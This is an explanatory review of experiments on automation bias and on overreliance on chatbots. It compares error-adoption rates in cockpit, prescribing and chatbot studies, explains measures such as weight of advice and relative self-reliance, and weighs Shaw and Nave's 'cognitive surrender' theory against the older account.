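# Do people accept chatbot errors more readily than errors from older decision aids?

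## Background: three kinds of experiment and how they count errors

A decision aid is software that alerts a person or recommends a judgment or action, but leaves the decision to them. Examples include cockpit warning systems, diagnostic programs and statistical forecasts, all of which sometimes make mistakes. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments to find out how often people follow an aid's advice when it is wrong. They call it automation bias when people use an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves.

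A chatbot fits the same definition when a person asks it for advice and then decides. Unlike older aids, chatbots cover almost any subject and answer in ordinary sentences. In newer experiments, researchers put wrong answers into a chatbot's replies and count how many users adopt them. Comparing percentages from these experiments with those from studies of older aids is not enough to show whether people accept chatbot errors more readily, because the experiments use different tasks and count different things as errors.

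Most of the evidence comes from three experimental designs, and an invented example can show how they differ. A rectangular tank is 50 centimetres long, 50 wide and 40 deep, so its volume is 100,000 cubic centimetres, or 100 litres. In each design, someone has to work with that volume, and the advice wrongly gives it as 200 litres.

### An aid that flags or recommends

Suppose a worker in a simulated control room has to fill a tank. The screen shows the tank's measurements, the amount the pump will deliver, and a panel where monitoring software posts warnings and instructions. The software is usually right, but the experimenters have arranged for it to fail in two ways.

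In one failure, the pump is already set to 100 litres and a message tells the worker to change it to 200. This message is a planted error, meaning wrong advice that the experimenters included on purpose. A worker who obeys it makes a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice. In the other failure, the pump is set to 200 litres, the tank is about to overflow, and no message appears. A worker who lets the pump run makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

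*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment of this kind with 80 undergraduates. On a simplified flight display, they used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft's symbol passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid gave no prompt for six of the session's 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who checked could catch either kind of failure.

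Only a complete lack of response counted as an omission error, because even a wrong button press showed that the student had noticed the event. A commission error meant making the response that the aid had wrongly called for. By Skitka's definition, a person can make a commission error either by following the instruction without checking it or by following it despite seeing the contrary evidence.

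The students without the aid faced the same six unprompted events, which provided an unaided baseline, a measure of how people do without advice. Some people will overlook a gauge with or without software, so only the misses beyond that baseline are attributed to the aid. Skitka collected no such baseline for commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow an instruction that never appeared. A baseline would be possible with the tank, since a few workers without software might set the pump to 200 through their own arithmetic mistakes.

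### An advisor who offers a number after a first estimate

Psychologists who study advice in general use a different procedure, the judge-advisor experiment, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. For example, the judge sees a photograph of the tank without its measurements and guesses 100 litres. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate of 200 litres and gives a final answer of 130. The advice may come from another person, a group or an algorithm, according to *Advice Taking When the Stakes Are High* (2025). The design also suits numerical forecasts.

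Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In the first round, students typed a best estimate for each event, with a low and a high bound. In the second, they saw each question again with their own estimate and an advisor's, and gave a final estimate. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The computer drew the advice at random from fifty estimates that other people had made earlier. The advice contained no planted errors, but some of it was good and some was poor, roughly as it would be if the student had asked a classmate. In two further studies, the computer chose or constructed advice that was close to the student's own estimate, moderately far from it, or very far from it.

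The usual measure in this research is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the tank this is (130 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge kept the first estimate, 1 means the judge adopted the advice, and 0.5 means the judge weighted the two equally. The formula also works when the advice is below the first estimate. A student who first dates the canal to 1905, sees advice of 1830 and settles on 1875 has moved 30 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.4.

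The fraction is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. If the judge's final answer is 90 litres or 220, the fraction is below 0 or above 1 and no longer describes a blend of two opinions, so Yaniv treats the measure as well defined only when the final answer lies between the first estimate and the advice. The weight also does not show whether the judge's estimate improved. The judge who moves from 100 to 130 litres has made a correct estimate worse, but the weight would also be 0.3 if the tank held 200 litres and the move had made the estimate more accurate.

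Many decisions can't be answered on a scale, so researchers count how often people change their minds. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified a review alone, saw a program's verdict, and could then change the answer. The researchers picked the sixteen reviews so that the program was wrong on eight, far more often than it would normally be.

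A two-choice version of the tank item shows how. People look at photographs of various tanks and say whether each holds more than 150 litres, then see advice and answer again. Out of 100 such trials, suppose that the first answer and the advice agree in 60 and disagree in 40. The 40 disagreements might turn out like this:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 |
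| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 |

The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's misjudgment of their own competence affects their use of AI advice, gives it as:

switch fraction = changes to the advice / initial disagreements

People switched to the advice in 5 + 9 = 14 of the 40 disagreements, so the switch fraction is 0.35. This fraction counts both changes for the worse and changes for the better.

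Relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, keeps them apart. It covers only the cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong, and gives the share in which the person stays right:

relative self-reliance = cases where the person stays right / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Here that is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. In the other 5 cases, people abandoned a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. A person who ignored all advice would score a perfect 1, so Schemmer and colleagues also measure the share of wrong first answers that people correct after seeing right advice. In the table, that is 9 out of 20, or 0.45.

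Both measures leave out the 60 trials in which the first answer and the advice agreed. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when a person gives the same answer before and after matching advice, an experimenter cannot observe whether that person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. They ask for a first answer for the same reason, since without one an experimenter cannot tell whether the advice misled a person or the person would have got the item wrong alone.

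### A chatbot that answers in sentences

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text which sequences of words are likely, and it uses those patterns to generate replies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that models pick up correct spelling and well-formed prose because these follow patterns, but an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday follows none. The paper also notes that the usual tests of these models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A false reply can therefore appear in the same fluent and often confident language as a true one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons users find the errors hard to detect.

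Fluency here means how easily a reader takes in a text, whether or not it is true. Suppose someone types the tank's measurements into a chatbot and asks for its volume. The chatbot replies that volume is length times width times depth, that 50 × 50 × 40 comes to 200,000 cubic centimetres, and that a litre is 1,000 cubic centimetres, so the tank holds 200 litres. The method and the conversion are correct, and only the product is wrong. A person who hands in 200 litres shows error adoption, which means giving the planted wrong answer as one's own final answer.

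Experimenters can make a chatbot give wrong answers on chosen problems in several ways. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave the model instructions, hidden from participants, that determined whether it would be right or wrong on each problem. Participants could consult the chatbot if they wished while solving reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short questions with tempting wrong answers. Another group solved the problems without a chatbot to provide a baseline.

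Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, first chose questions that a language model was likely to get wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which people seldom write about online. Several of the newest models could answer many of the questions, so the researchers used one that failed on nearly all of them. This first version of the experiment selected errors instead of planting them. In a second version, the researchers wrote three wrong replies to each question in advance and showed one at random to anyone who asked for advice. They too had a group without AI, and everyone could answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

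*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment closer to office work. Participants completed three timed tasks on a split screen, with the task on one side and a chatbot and a search engine on the other. The researchers inserted plausible false information into the chatbot's replies and looked for traces of it in what people submitted. Unlike a single answer such as "200 litres", these submissions can contain part of an error or reflect it indirectly.

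Chatbot experiments often report a follow rate, the share of final answers that match the advice among the trials a study counts. The choice of which trials to count is one reason different measures can give different numbers for the same behaviour. If 120 people have access to the chatbot, 80 open it, and 60 of those 80 hand in its answer of 200 litres while nobody else does, the follow rate is 75 percent among people who consulted the chatbot and 50 percent among everyone who could have. The agreement fraction in *Knowing About Knowing* is a follow rate over all decisions, including those where the advice was right and those where the person already agreed with it.

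An unaided baseline helps to interpret whichever rate a study reports. If 12 of another 120 people, working without a chatbot, also arrive at 200 litres, 10 percent make this mistake on their own, and access to the chatbot accounts for the remaining 40 percentage points.

The order of events also differs from that in the judge-advisor procedure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them had people answer before they saw the advice. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, instead let participants consult the chatbot before committing to any answer. Without a first answer, researchers can't compute a weight of advice, a switch fraction or relative self-reliance. The unaided group's answers partly fill this gap by showing how often people in general solve the item, but they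 don't show what a particular user would have answered alone.

### Three views and where they part

Three views of how the older and newer results relate have some support among researchers. One is that chatbots produce the familiar automation bias. On this view, the person who hands in the chatbot's 200 litres is doing the same thing as the worker at the pump, and replacing a warning panel with a paragraph of text changes only how the information is presented.

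Another view is that chatbots make people more credulous than older aids did. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they present their theory as going further than automation bias. In their account, quick, fluent answers that seem authoritative can lead people to skip reasoning altogether.

The judge-advisor tradition supports the opposite view, that people give advice too little weight. Yaniv's explanation is that people have access to the reasons behind their own estimate but not to the advisor's reasons, so their own estimate seems better founded. Someone who holds this view would expect most judges to behave like the one who moves only from 100 to 130 litres, and would look for something unusual in the situation of a worker who obeys the panel.

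The views differ on five points. The most basic is what the published rates measure, and whether commission errors, follow rates and weights of advice can be compared. The second is whether natural language itself makes an error easier to accept, apart from the other differences between a chatbot and an alert. The third is whether the same conditions, such as time pressure or a user's trust in the system, raise and lower acceptance for both kinds of aid. The fourth is who took part, since professionals, students and paid online participants bring different knowledge and habits to the task. The fifth is what participants had at stake. The stakes in these experiments range from nothing to a small payment for each correct answer, and they are much higher in a cockpit or a hospital.

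## The view that chatbots produce the familiar automation bias

People who hold this view think little in the chatbot results needs a new explanation. Many older aids could only post a short message on a screen, yet in several experiments most people acted on the aids' mistakes. Airline pilots did so in the early 1990s, and medical students in 2017.

### Wrong advice in the cockpit

By the early 1990s, airlines had automated much of pilots' routine work, hoping to reduce human error. Psychologists working with NASA asked whether the computers were also introducing errors. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had pilots handle a damaged engine in a full flight simulator. The automated system indicated that one engine should be shut down, while the ordinary instruments indicated the other. Of the pilots using an electronic checklist, 75 percent followed its wrong recommendation,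 while 25 percent of those using a paper checklist made the same mistake. With the paper group as a rough baseline, the electronic checklist accounts for about 50 percentage points of the error.

In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998, *Automation Bias*) found that pilots missed 55 percent of the problems that the automation failed to report. When a false alert announced an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, even though its other readings were normal. This is weaker evidence of credulity than the checklist result, because an engine fire is so dangerous that shutting down on a doubtful alarm may be defensible.

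In Skitka's flight simulation, 80 students each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. The aid announced 94 percent of the events, and 94 percent of its instructions were right. A wrong instruction could be obvious, such as a message that a gauge was in the red zone while that gauge, on the same screen, showed a normal value.

When questioned afterwards, all the students who had the aid remembered that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Yet they had followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Only one student followed none, while 59 percent followed at least four and 23 percent followed all six.

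Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, about 41 percent. Students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed an average of 0.18, or 3 percent.

Over the whole session, though, students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because they did better whenever the aid was right. Habitually following the aid therefore helped on average, even though it led to errors that unaided students hardly ever made. The students who used the aid guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its instructions were right. Both guesses were well below the true figures, so an inflated opinion of the aid's accuracy can't explain why they followed it.

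Like a chatbot, this aid communicated in words. Its terse messages appeared in one corner of the screen and gave no reasons, and students could not ask questions or request a second opinion. If such messages were enough to make people follow 65 percent of wrong instructions, then people can accept errors at a high rate without fluent prose. The result does not show whether fluent prose would have raised the figure further.

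### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

The 65 percent includes students who never checked the gauges and any who checked but trusted the aid anyway. If people mostly fail to check, a chatbot whose answers are tedious to verify would lead to the same failure seen with older aids. If people see contrary evidence but dismiss it because it conflicts with a machine's output, a more persuasive machine might lead them to dismiss such evidence more often.

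Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios that showed people the conflicting evidence, so nobody could miss it. In one, 70 students imagined piloting an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student faced this choice 18 times. Skitka varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges (each was right 90, 80 or 50 percent of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

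Each choice in the computer's favour scored +1 and each choice in the gauges' favour scored −1. The computer and the gauges were the more reliable source equally often, so a group with no preference would average zero and one that always deferred to the computer would average +1. The students averaged 0.01.

But few individual students averaged zero. Their averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka took this to mean that some people systematically favour computers and others favour gauges. These preferences could have been mild, because the two sources were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 choices. A student who followed the more reliable source in the other 12 would average +0.33 (6/18) by siding with the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by siding with the gauges.

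Two more scenarios produced averages near zero, at −0.01 for 69 students who imagined driving a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about the engine, and 0.04 for 61 students who imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. In both, however, students leaned toward whichever source indicated a need for action over the one that implied all was well. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 in the computer's favour when the computer recommended an emergency shutdown, and 0.38 in the gauges' favour when the gauges indicated a fault and the computer reported no problem. This preference for acting was stronger when an undetected fault could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, it appeared only when students imagined pulling over in a safe neighbourhood, not a dangerous one.

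In the flight simulation, every wrong instruction from the aid was to take some action, while the gauges often indicated that students should do nothing. Part of the 65 percent may therefore reflect a preference for acting over waiting. By contrast, a chatbot user who rejects an answer to a reasoning problem usually has to produce another one.

Skitka concluded from the three averages near zero that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they do not look for other evidence. This does not necessarily follow, because the scenarios gave students exact reliability figures, which the students in the flight simulation never had. Someone who chooses sensibly on paper may also discount a gauge's reading while busy with a joystick.

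*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) summarises later studies, which support both explanations. People who followed wrong advice tended to have consulted less of the information that could have exposed the error, but some had consulted all of it and followed the advice anyway, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) also caution against treating complacency as the natural explanation. They argue that the errors may come from complex reasoning under uncertainty, in which a person's use of the computer depends on the case, the person's skill and the computer's design. If so, the term "automation bias" may cover several processes with similar results. That would make it harder to show that chatbots produce the same bias, because matching error rates could have different causes.

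### The same errors in medicine

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found automation bias even when people had only one task. Most specialists had thought it arose only when people divided their attention among several tasks, as pilots do, which would have excluded someone asking a chatbot a single question. The single tasks that showed the bias typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's output was hard to check. Many questions that people bring to chatbots fit that description. Lyell and Coiera also noted that few of the studies had reported a statistical test against a control group, so the older evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

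Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment does have a control condition. They recruited 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree and had them prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Only one drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. For some patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For others, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, and for the rest it gave no warnings. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them in a built-in drug reference and believe the reference if the two disagreed.

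After a false alarm, the students left out the safe drug in 64.3 percent of cases. Without any alerts, they left out such a drug in 7.4 percent. This baseline, which Skitka's experiment lacked, indicates that the alert itself caused most of the commission errors. The 64.3 percent rate is close to Skitka's 65 percent, although the tasks have little in common. The paper's abstract gives commission errors of 51.7 to 65.8 percent, depending on the type of case, but these figures are percentage-point differences from the baseline rather than error rates.

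When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, the students missed it in 77.8 percent of cases. Because they found the task hard, they also missed it in 49.1 percent of cases without software, so the faulty software added 28.7 percentage points to these omission errors. False alarms added 56.9 points to commission errors, although the resulting error rate was lower. Correct alerts reduced the misses to 8.3 percent.

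Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated patient records significantly changed how often the students followed false alarms or overlooked dangerous drugs that the software had missed. This supports Lyell and Coiera's point that the bias can appear even when people aren't doing several tasks at once, though Lyell and colleagues suspect that their complicated cases were not much harder than the simple ones. The participants were also trainees with no real patients at risk, and the researchers warn against treating the error rates as estimates for hospitals.

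Pooled results from other medical experiments are more modest. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) combined four studies in which people worked either with faulty computer output or without it. In three of them, clinicians read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten medication orders. All four studies date from 1995 to 2009 and used computer output in the form of text, so written output from machines was misleading clinicians long before chatbots.

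People made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent) with the faulty output and in 172 of 407 cases (42 percent) without it. Goddard's pooled risk ratio, which is the risk of error with the faulty output divided by the risk without it, was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so the faulty output raised the risk by about a quarter.

One of the electrocardiogram studies shows why the baseline matters. People made the error in 55 of 63 cases (87 percent) with a wrong computer report, but people without the report made the same error in 40 of 57 cases (70 percent), so the first figure alone overstates the report's influence. In the prescribing experiment, by contrast, a false alarm made students almost nine times as likely to leave out a safe drug, because they seldom did so on their own.

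Goddard's own experiment produced a much lower number. Twenty-six general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 fictional patients, saw a computer's advice on each one and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong in 156 of the 520 cases, or 30 percent. The doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2 percent of all cases, so wrong advice could have prompted such a change in at most about 17 percent of the cases where it appeared. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4 to 58.3 percent after the advice. Goddard found similar results in four earlier studies, where clinicians changed right answers to wrong ones in 6 to 11 percent of cases.

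The cockpit figures are not entirely settled either. Goddard's review lists a 1997 publication by Mosier's team with the same 55 percent omission error rate but a commission error rate of zero. That is hard to reconcile with the false fire alert that every pilot obeyed.

High acceptance of machine error is an old finding, but not a universal one. Simple alerts had already produced error adoption of 65 percent in Skitka's simulation and 64 percent in the prescribing experiment, though neither result shows that every kind of aid has this effect. A chatbot experiment could therefore report error adoption of about two-thirds without exceeding these earlier results.

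### Three proposed causes and their extension to AI

Similar rates would be stronger evidence of a shared bias if the causes were also the same. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review in the journal *Human Factors*, describes three causes of automation bias: people save mental effort, credit machines with authority, and share responsibility with the machine as they would with a colleague.

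The effort explanation is that people avoid demanding thought when a shortcut usually works. About one in sixteen of the instructions in Skitka's simulation was wrong, so a student who checked every one would nearly always have found no error and would have had somewhat less attention for the other tasks. The scenario results fit this explanation, since the apparent bias toward the computer disappeared when looking at the gauges took no effort.

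Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a more direct test in which 2,784 people checked annotations that carried an AI label. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

That second result supports the idea that people treat machines as authorities, assuming that a computer has better information or analyses it better than they can. The evidence from Skitka is mixed. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions and missed more events it did not announce. But their belief was reasonable, because the aid made students more accurate over the whole session. When a scenario described the computer and the gauges as equally reliable, students showed no significant preference for the computer.

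A third possible cause is that people feel less responsible when they have an aid. People often put in less effort in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and a person might treat an aid as another member of the group. In the flight simulation, students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, Skitka asked about responsibility only after the session, so some students may have been describing what they had just done rather than what had caused it.

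A follow-up experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Both people in a pair may have already left the monitoring to the aid. Alternatively, having a partner may have raised the chance of spotting a problem but also given each person another reason to relax, so that the two effects cancelled out.

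Skitka also told some students that they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to each message for half of the crews. Neither step significantly reduced errors. Students who heard an explanation of omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check, but the two groups missed equal numbers of unannounced events. Experiments that hold people accountable for their decisions test the responsibility explanation more directly and have had mixed results.

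Some researchers expected these causes to apply to chatbots before there was much evidence. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, predicted that clinicians would defer to the models' false statements because accepting an automated answer is usually easiest. Its evidence came from older aids, including the alerts in the prescribing experiment.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of AI-assisted decisions, with 19,774 participants in total. It connects automation bias with people's tendency to minimise mental effort and confirms some of the earlier findings about trust and attention. It also covers influences that earlier reviews had stressed less, including how much users know about AI and how complex the system's explanations are. Explanations did not reliably help, and some increased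 misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. The old alerts gave little or no explanation, whereas chatbots typically explain their answers at length, so the older experiments may be a poor guide on this point.

Bengio and colleagues take a similar position under the heading "Automation bias persists with new AI tools". They suggest that people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of error, consider the system's judgment better than their own, or prefer mental shortcuts. They also list greater accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation, which fits the responsibility explanation. Some of their evidence fits the term "automation bias" only loosely. They cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help and shifted their opinions toward those it suggested. An opinion can't be checked against a correct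 answer, so this shift differs from obeying a false alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also traces the bias from aviation through medical decision software to AI. Its clearest experimental estimate of the bias comes from radiologists reading mammograms. The review raises the possibility that generative models make the bias more likely, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

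## The view that chatbots make people more credulous

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, think that chatbots do more than strengthen an old bias. Nave told the school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton, that earlier technology let people hand over particular tasks, "like using a calculator or using GPS", but that the new devices "can replace thinking itself". If so, the worker who sets the pump to 200 litres and the person who hands in a chatbot's answer of 200 litres make different mistakes, because the worker fails to check an instruction while the chatbot user never works on the problem.

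### AI as a third system of thought

Shaw and Nave start from dual-process theories, which psychologists have used for decades to explain judgment. These theories distinguish quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). Suppose a kettle and a mug cost 44 dollars together, and the kettle costs 40 dollars more than the mug. Most people first think the mug costs 4 dollars. But then the kettle would cost 44 dollars and the pair 48, so anyone who checks will see that the mug costs 2 dollars.

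Both kinds of thinking happen inside a person's head. Shaw and Nave argue that these two no longer cover how people reason, and they add a System 3, or "artificial cognition". They define it as automatic, data-driven reasoning that happens outside the brain and responds to the user in real time.

Three systems allow several routes from a question to an answer. In cognitive offloading, a person keeps working on the problem but gives part of it to the machine, such as by asking a chatbot to turn the kettle puzzle into an equation and then solving the equation themselves. In cognitive surrender, the person glances at the puzzle, gets the chatbot's answer and adopts it without checking. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, in which the person skips even the glance, and mixed routes, in which people verify an answer before adopting it or reject it after thinking again. A surprising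 or awkward reply can make people deliberate more.

Their full definition of cognitive surrender is a "tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to System 3, particularly when its output is fluent, confident or easy to obtain. They say they build on the ideas of automation bias and offloading, but that these can't fully explain surrender. Offloading is a strategic choice about one task, whereas people who surrender give up the reasoning itself. They describe automation bias as a matter of specific omission and commission errors, and surrender as "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence" in which people "stop deliberative thinking altogether". They also claim to add an account of how people decide, from moment to moment, whether to offload to a machine, trust it or override it.

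The contrast with automation bias is less sharp than this suggests, because that term already covered letting an aid replace one's own thinking, which is close to what Shaw and Nave call surrender. System 3 also includes recommender systems and rule-based algorithms, so the software that warned medical students about dangerous drugs could qualify. Shaw and Nave use following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets as an early example of surrender, and using GPS as a later example of offloading. Their theory therefore separates thinking with machines from thinking without them. Concluding that people accept a chatbot's errors more readily than an older aid's requires further premises, such as the effect of fluent language.

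Other researchers have adopted the distinction between surrender and offloading. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained. It argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made work much more efficient without that loss, because students still did the reasoning. This is some evidence that chatbots differ from earlier tools, but it concerns learning rather than the acceptance of errors, and a student who copies only correct answers may learn nothing without ever accepting a mistake.

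### Seven puzzles and an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran Study 1 in a university laboratory with 359 participants. They randomly assigned 121 to work alone and 238 to work with ChatGPT available in a window within the survey. Everyone answered seven puzzles like the one about the kettle, each with a correct numerical answer and a tempting wrong one.

On each puzzle, the chatbot randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. It presented either answer confidently, with a short explanation, and otherwise behaved normally.

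| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants opened the chatbot | 54.4% of trials | 52.8% of trials | n/a |
| They followed its answer, when they had opened it | 92.7% | 79.8% | n/a |
| Their final answer was correct, over all trials | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |

Participants who could consult a chatbot answered correctly 25.2 percentage points more often than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 14.3 points less often when it was wrong. These differences understate the chatbot's effect on people who consulted it, because they include the many trials in which participants didn't open it.

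The 79.8 percent follow rate is higher than the 65 percent in Skitka's flight simulation and the 64 percent in the prescribing experiment, which would support the view that chatbots make people more credulous if the rates covered comparable trials. The chatbot rate counts only the trials on which participants had chosen to ask for help, whereas the older alerts appeared whether or not anyone wanted them. Participants consulted the chatbot and followed it on about 42 percent of all the trials on which it was set to be wrong (52.8 percent of trials multiplied by 79.8 percent).

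The follow rate also includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. Shaw and Nave had the chatbot give the wrong answer that intuition suggests, and people working alone got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong. Someone who answers 4 dollars after the chatbot gives that figure may already have believed it. If the whole 14.3-point loss came from the trials on which people opened the chatbot, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those trials by about 27 points. This estimate is rough, because people may have opened the chatbot mainly for puzzles they found hard, but the effect is still large.

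Participants rejected 20.2 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3 percent of its right ones, so they did not follow it blindly. Even someone who copied every answer could expect to get about half the puzzles right, slightly more than the 45.8 percent that people got right on their own. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a more accurate system may even be the best policy.

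The confidence ratings are more troubling. After the puzzles, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Those with the chatbot averaged 77.0, which was 11.7 points higher than the 65.3 average of those without it. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, its users' accuracy averages out at around 51 percent, only about 5 points above the other group's. Their confidence therefore rose roughly twice as much as their accuracy. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident, which suggests that many did not notice the errors.

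None of this establishes that participants stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments and looked at the trials where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People followed the wrong answer on 73.2 percent of these trials, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. On 19.7 percent, people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. On the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

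By this rule, a person has surrendered even if they worked hard on the kettle puzzle, arrived at 4 dollars and then asked the chatbot for confirmation, or if they studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. The rule identifies commission errors, but Shaw and Nave claim that surrender is something more. To support that claim, they would need evidence of what people did before and after they opened the chatbot, such as whether they had already tried the puzzle. They predicted that surrendering users would also give shorter justifications for their answers, but their main measures were accuracy, chatbot use, whether people followed the chatbot's answers, and confidence. One later experiment added time pressure and the other added payment with feedback, and the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered accuracy.

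### Reasons to expect a difference

Chatbots could make people more credulous even if Shaw and Nave's theory of a third system of thought is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose arguments don't depend on such a system, argue that language models raise "serious and unique concerns about overreliance", meaning reliance on a system beyond its actual capabilities. Between them, the two groups suggest several reasons why chatbots might differ from older aids, and any of these could be true even if the others are false.

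One argument for this view is that fluent text hides uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that language models can't reliably express doubt that might prompt a user to check, so users may mistake polished writing for accuracy. The probability that an answer is correct is also harder to calculate for a language model than for earlier predictive programs. Shaw and Nave add that fluent, confident answers weaken the internal signal that would normally lead a person to stop and think.

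This premise would lose support if people adopted the same wrong answer as often from clumsy or openly hesitant prose as from polished prose. Its strength also depends on which older aid the chatbot is compared with. Hidden uncertainty can't by itself explain why a chatbot would mislead people more than Skitka's short messages did, because those messages gave no indication of doubt either. Marcoccia and colleagues list trust, the reduced effort of committing to an answer, and fluency as possible explanations of their results, but don't choose among them.

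Another proposed reason is that a chatbot will answer almost any question. A cockpit fire alarm warns only of fires, but a chatbot that drafts a good letter will also give advice about a rash or a contract. Ibrahim and colleagues think this versatility can create "an illusion of universal competence" that masks weaknesses in particular subjects. They contrast language models with calculators, which may make people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic but are highly reliable at a clearly defined task, where errors usually matter little.

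If breadth matters, people should follow a general chatbot's errors more often than those of an otherwise identical program that covers only one subject. Equal rates would count against this premise, as would evidence that people trust a chatbot only on subjects where they have seen it succeed. Study 1 can't settle this, because it used only one kind of puzzle and every participant with a chatbot had a general one.

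Chatbots also give reasons for their answers, which older alerts seldom did. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models imitate experts by citing sources, organising their replies and phrasing claims assertively. Some models also display a "chain of thought", written steps leading to the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) examines how such reasoning encourages people to see a system as humanlike. It argues that a system that seems to have the relevant mental abilities becomes a plausible one to defer to. People might then delegate sensibly, or they might defer on matters beyond the system's abilities, and the paper treats this difference as the key issue.

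But explanations can also expose an error. A person who reads that 50 × 50 × 40 is 200,000 can do the multiplication and get 100,000, whereas an unexplained answer of 200 litres gives them no step to check. If people rejected explained errors more often than unexplained ones, this premise would be wrong. Shaw and Nave attached an explanation to every answer, so their results don't show what difference the explanations made. Romeo and Conti's review gives the premise some support, because it found that explanations sometimes increased misplaced trust.

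A chatbot's errors may also be hard to spot because they look like correct answers. True and false replies are both fluent, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a reply can be partly correct, as the one about the tank was.

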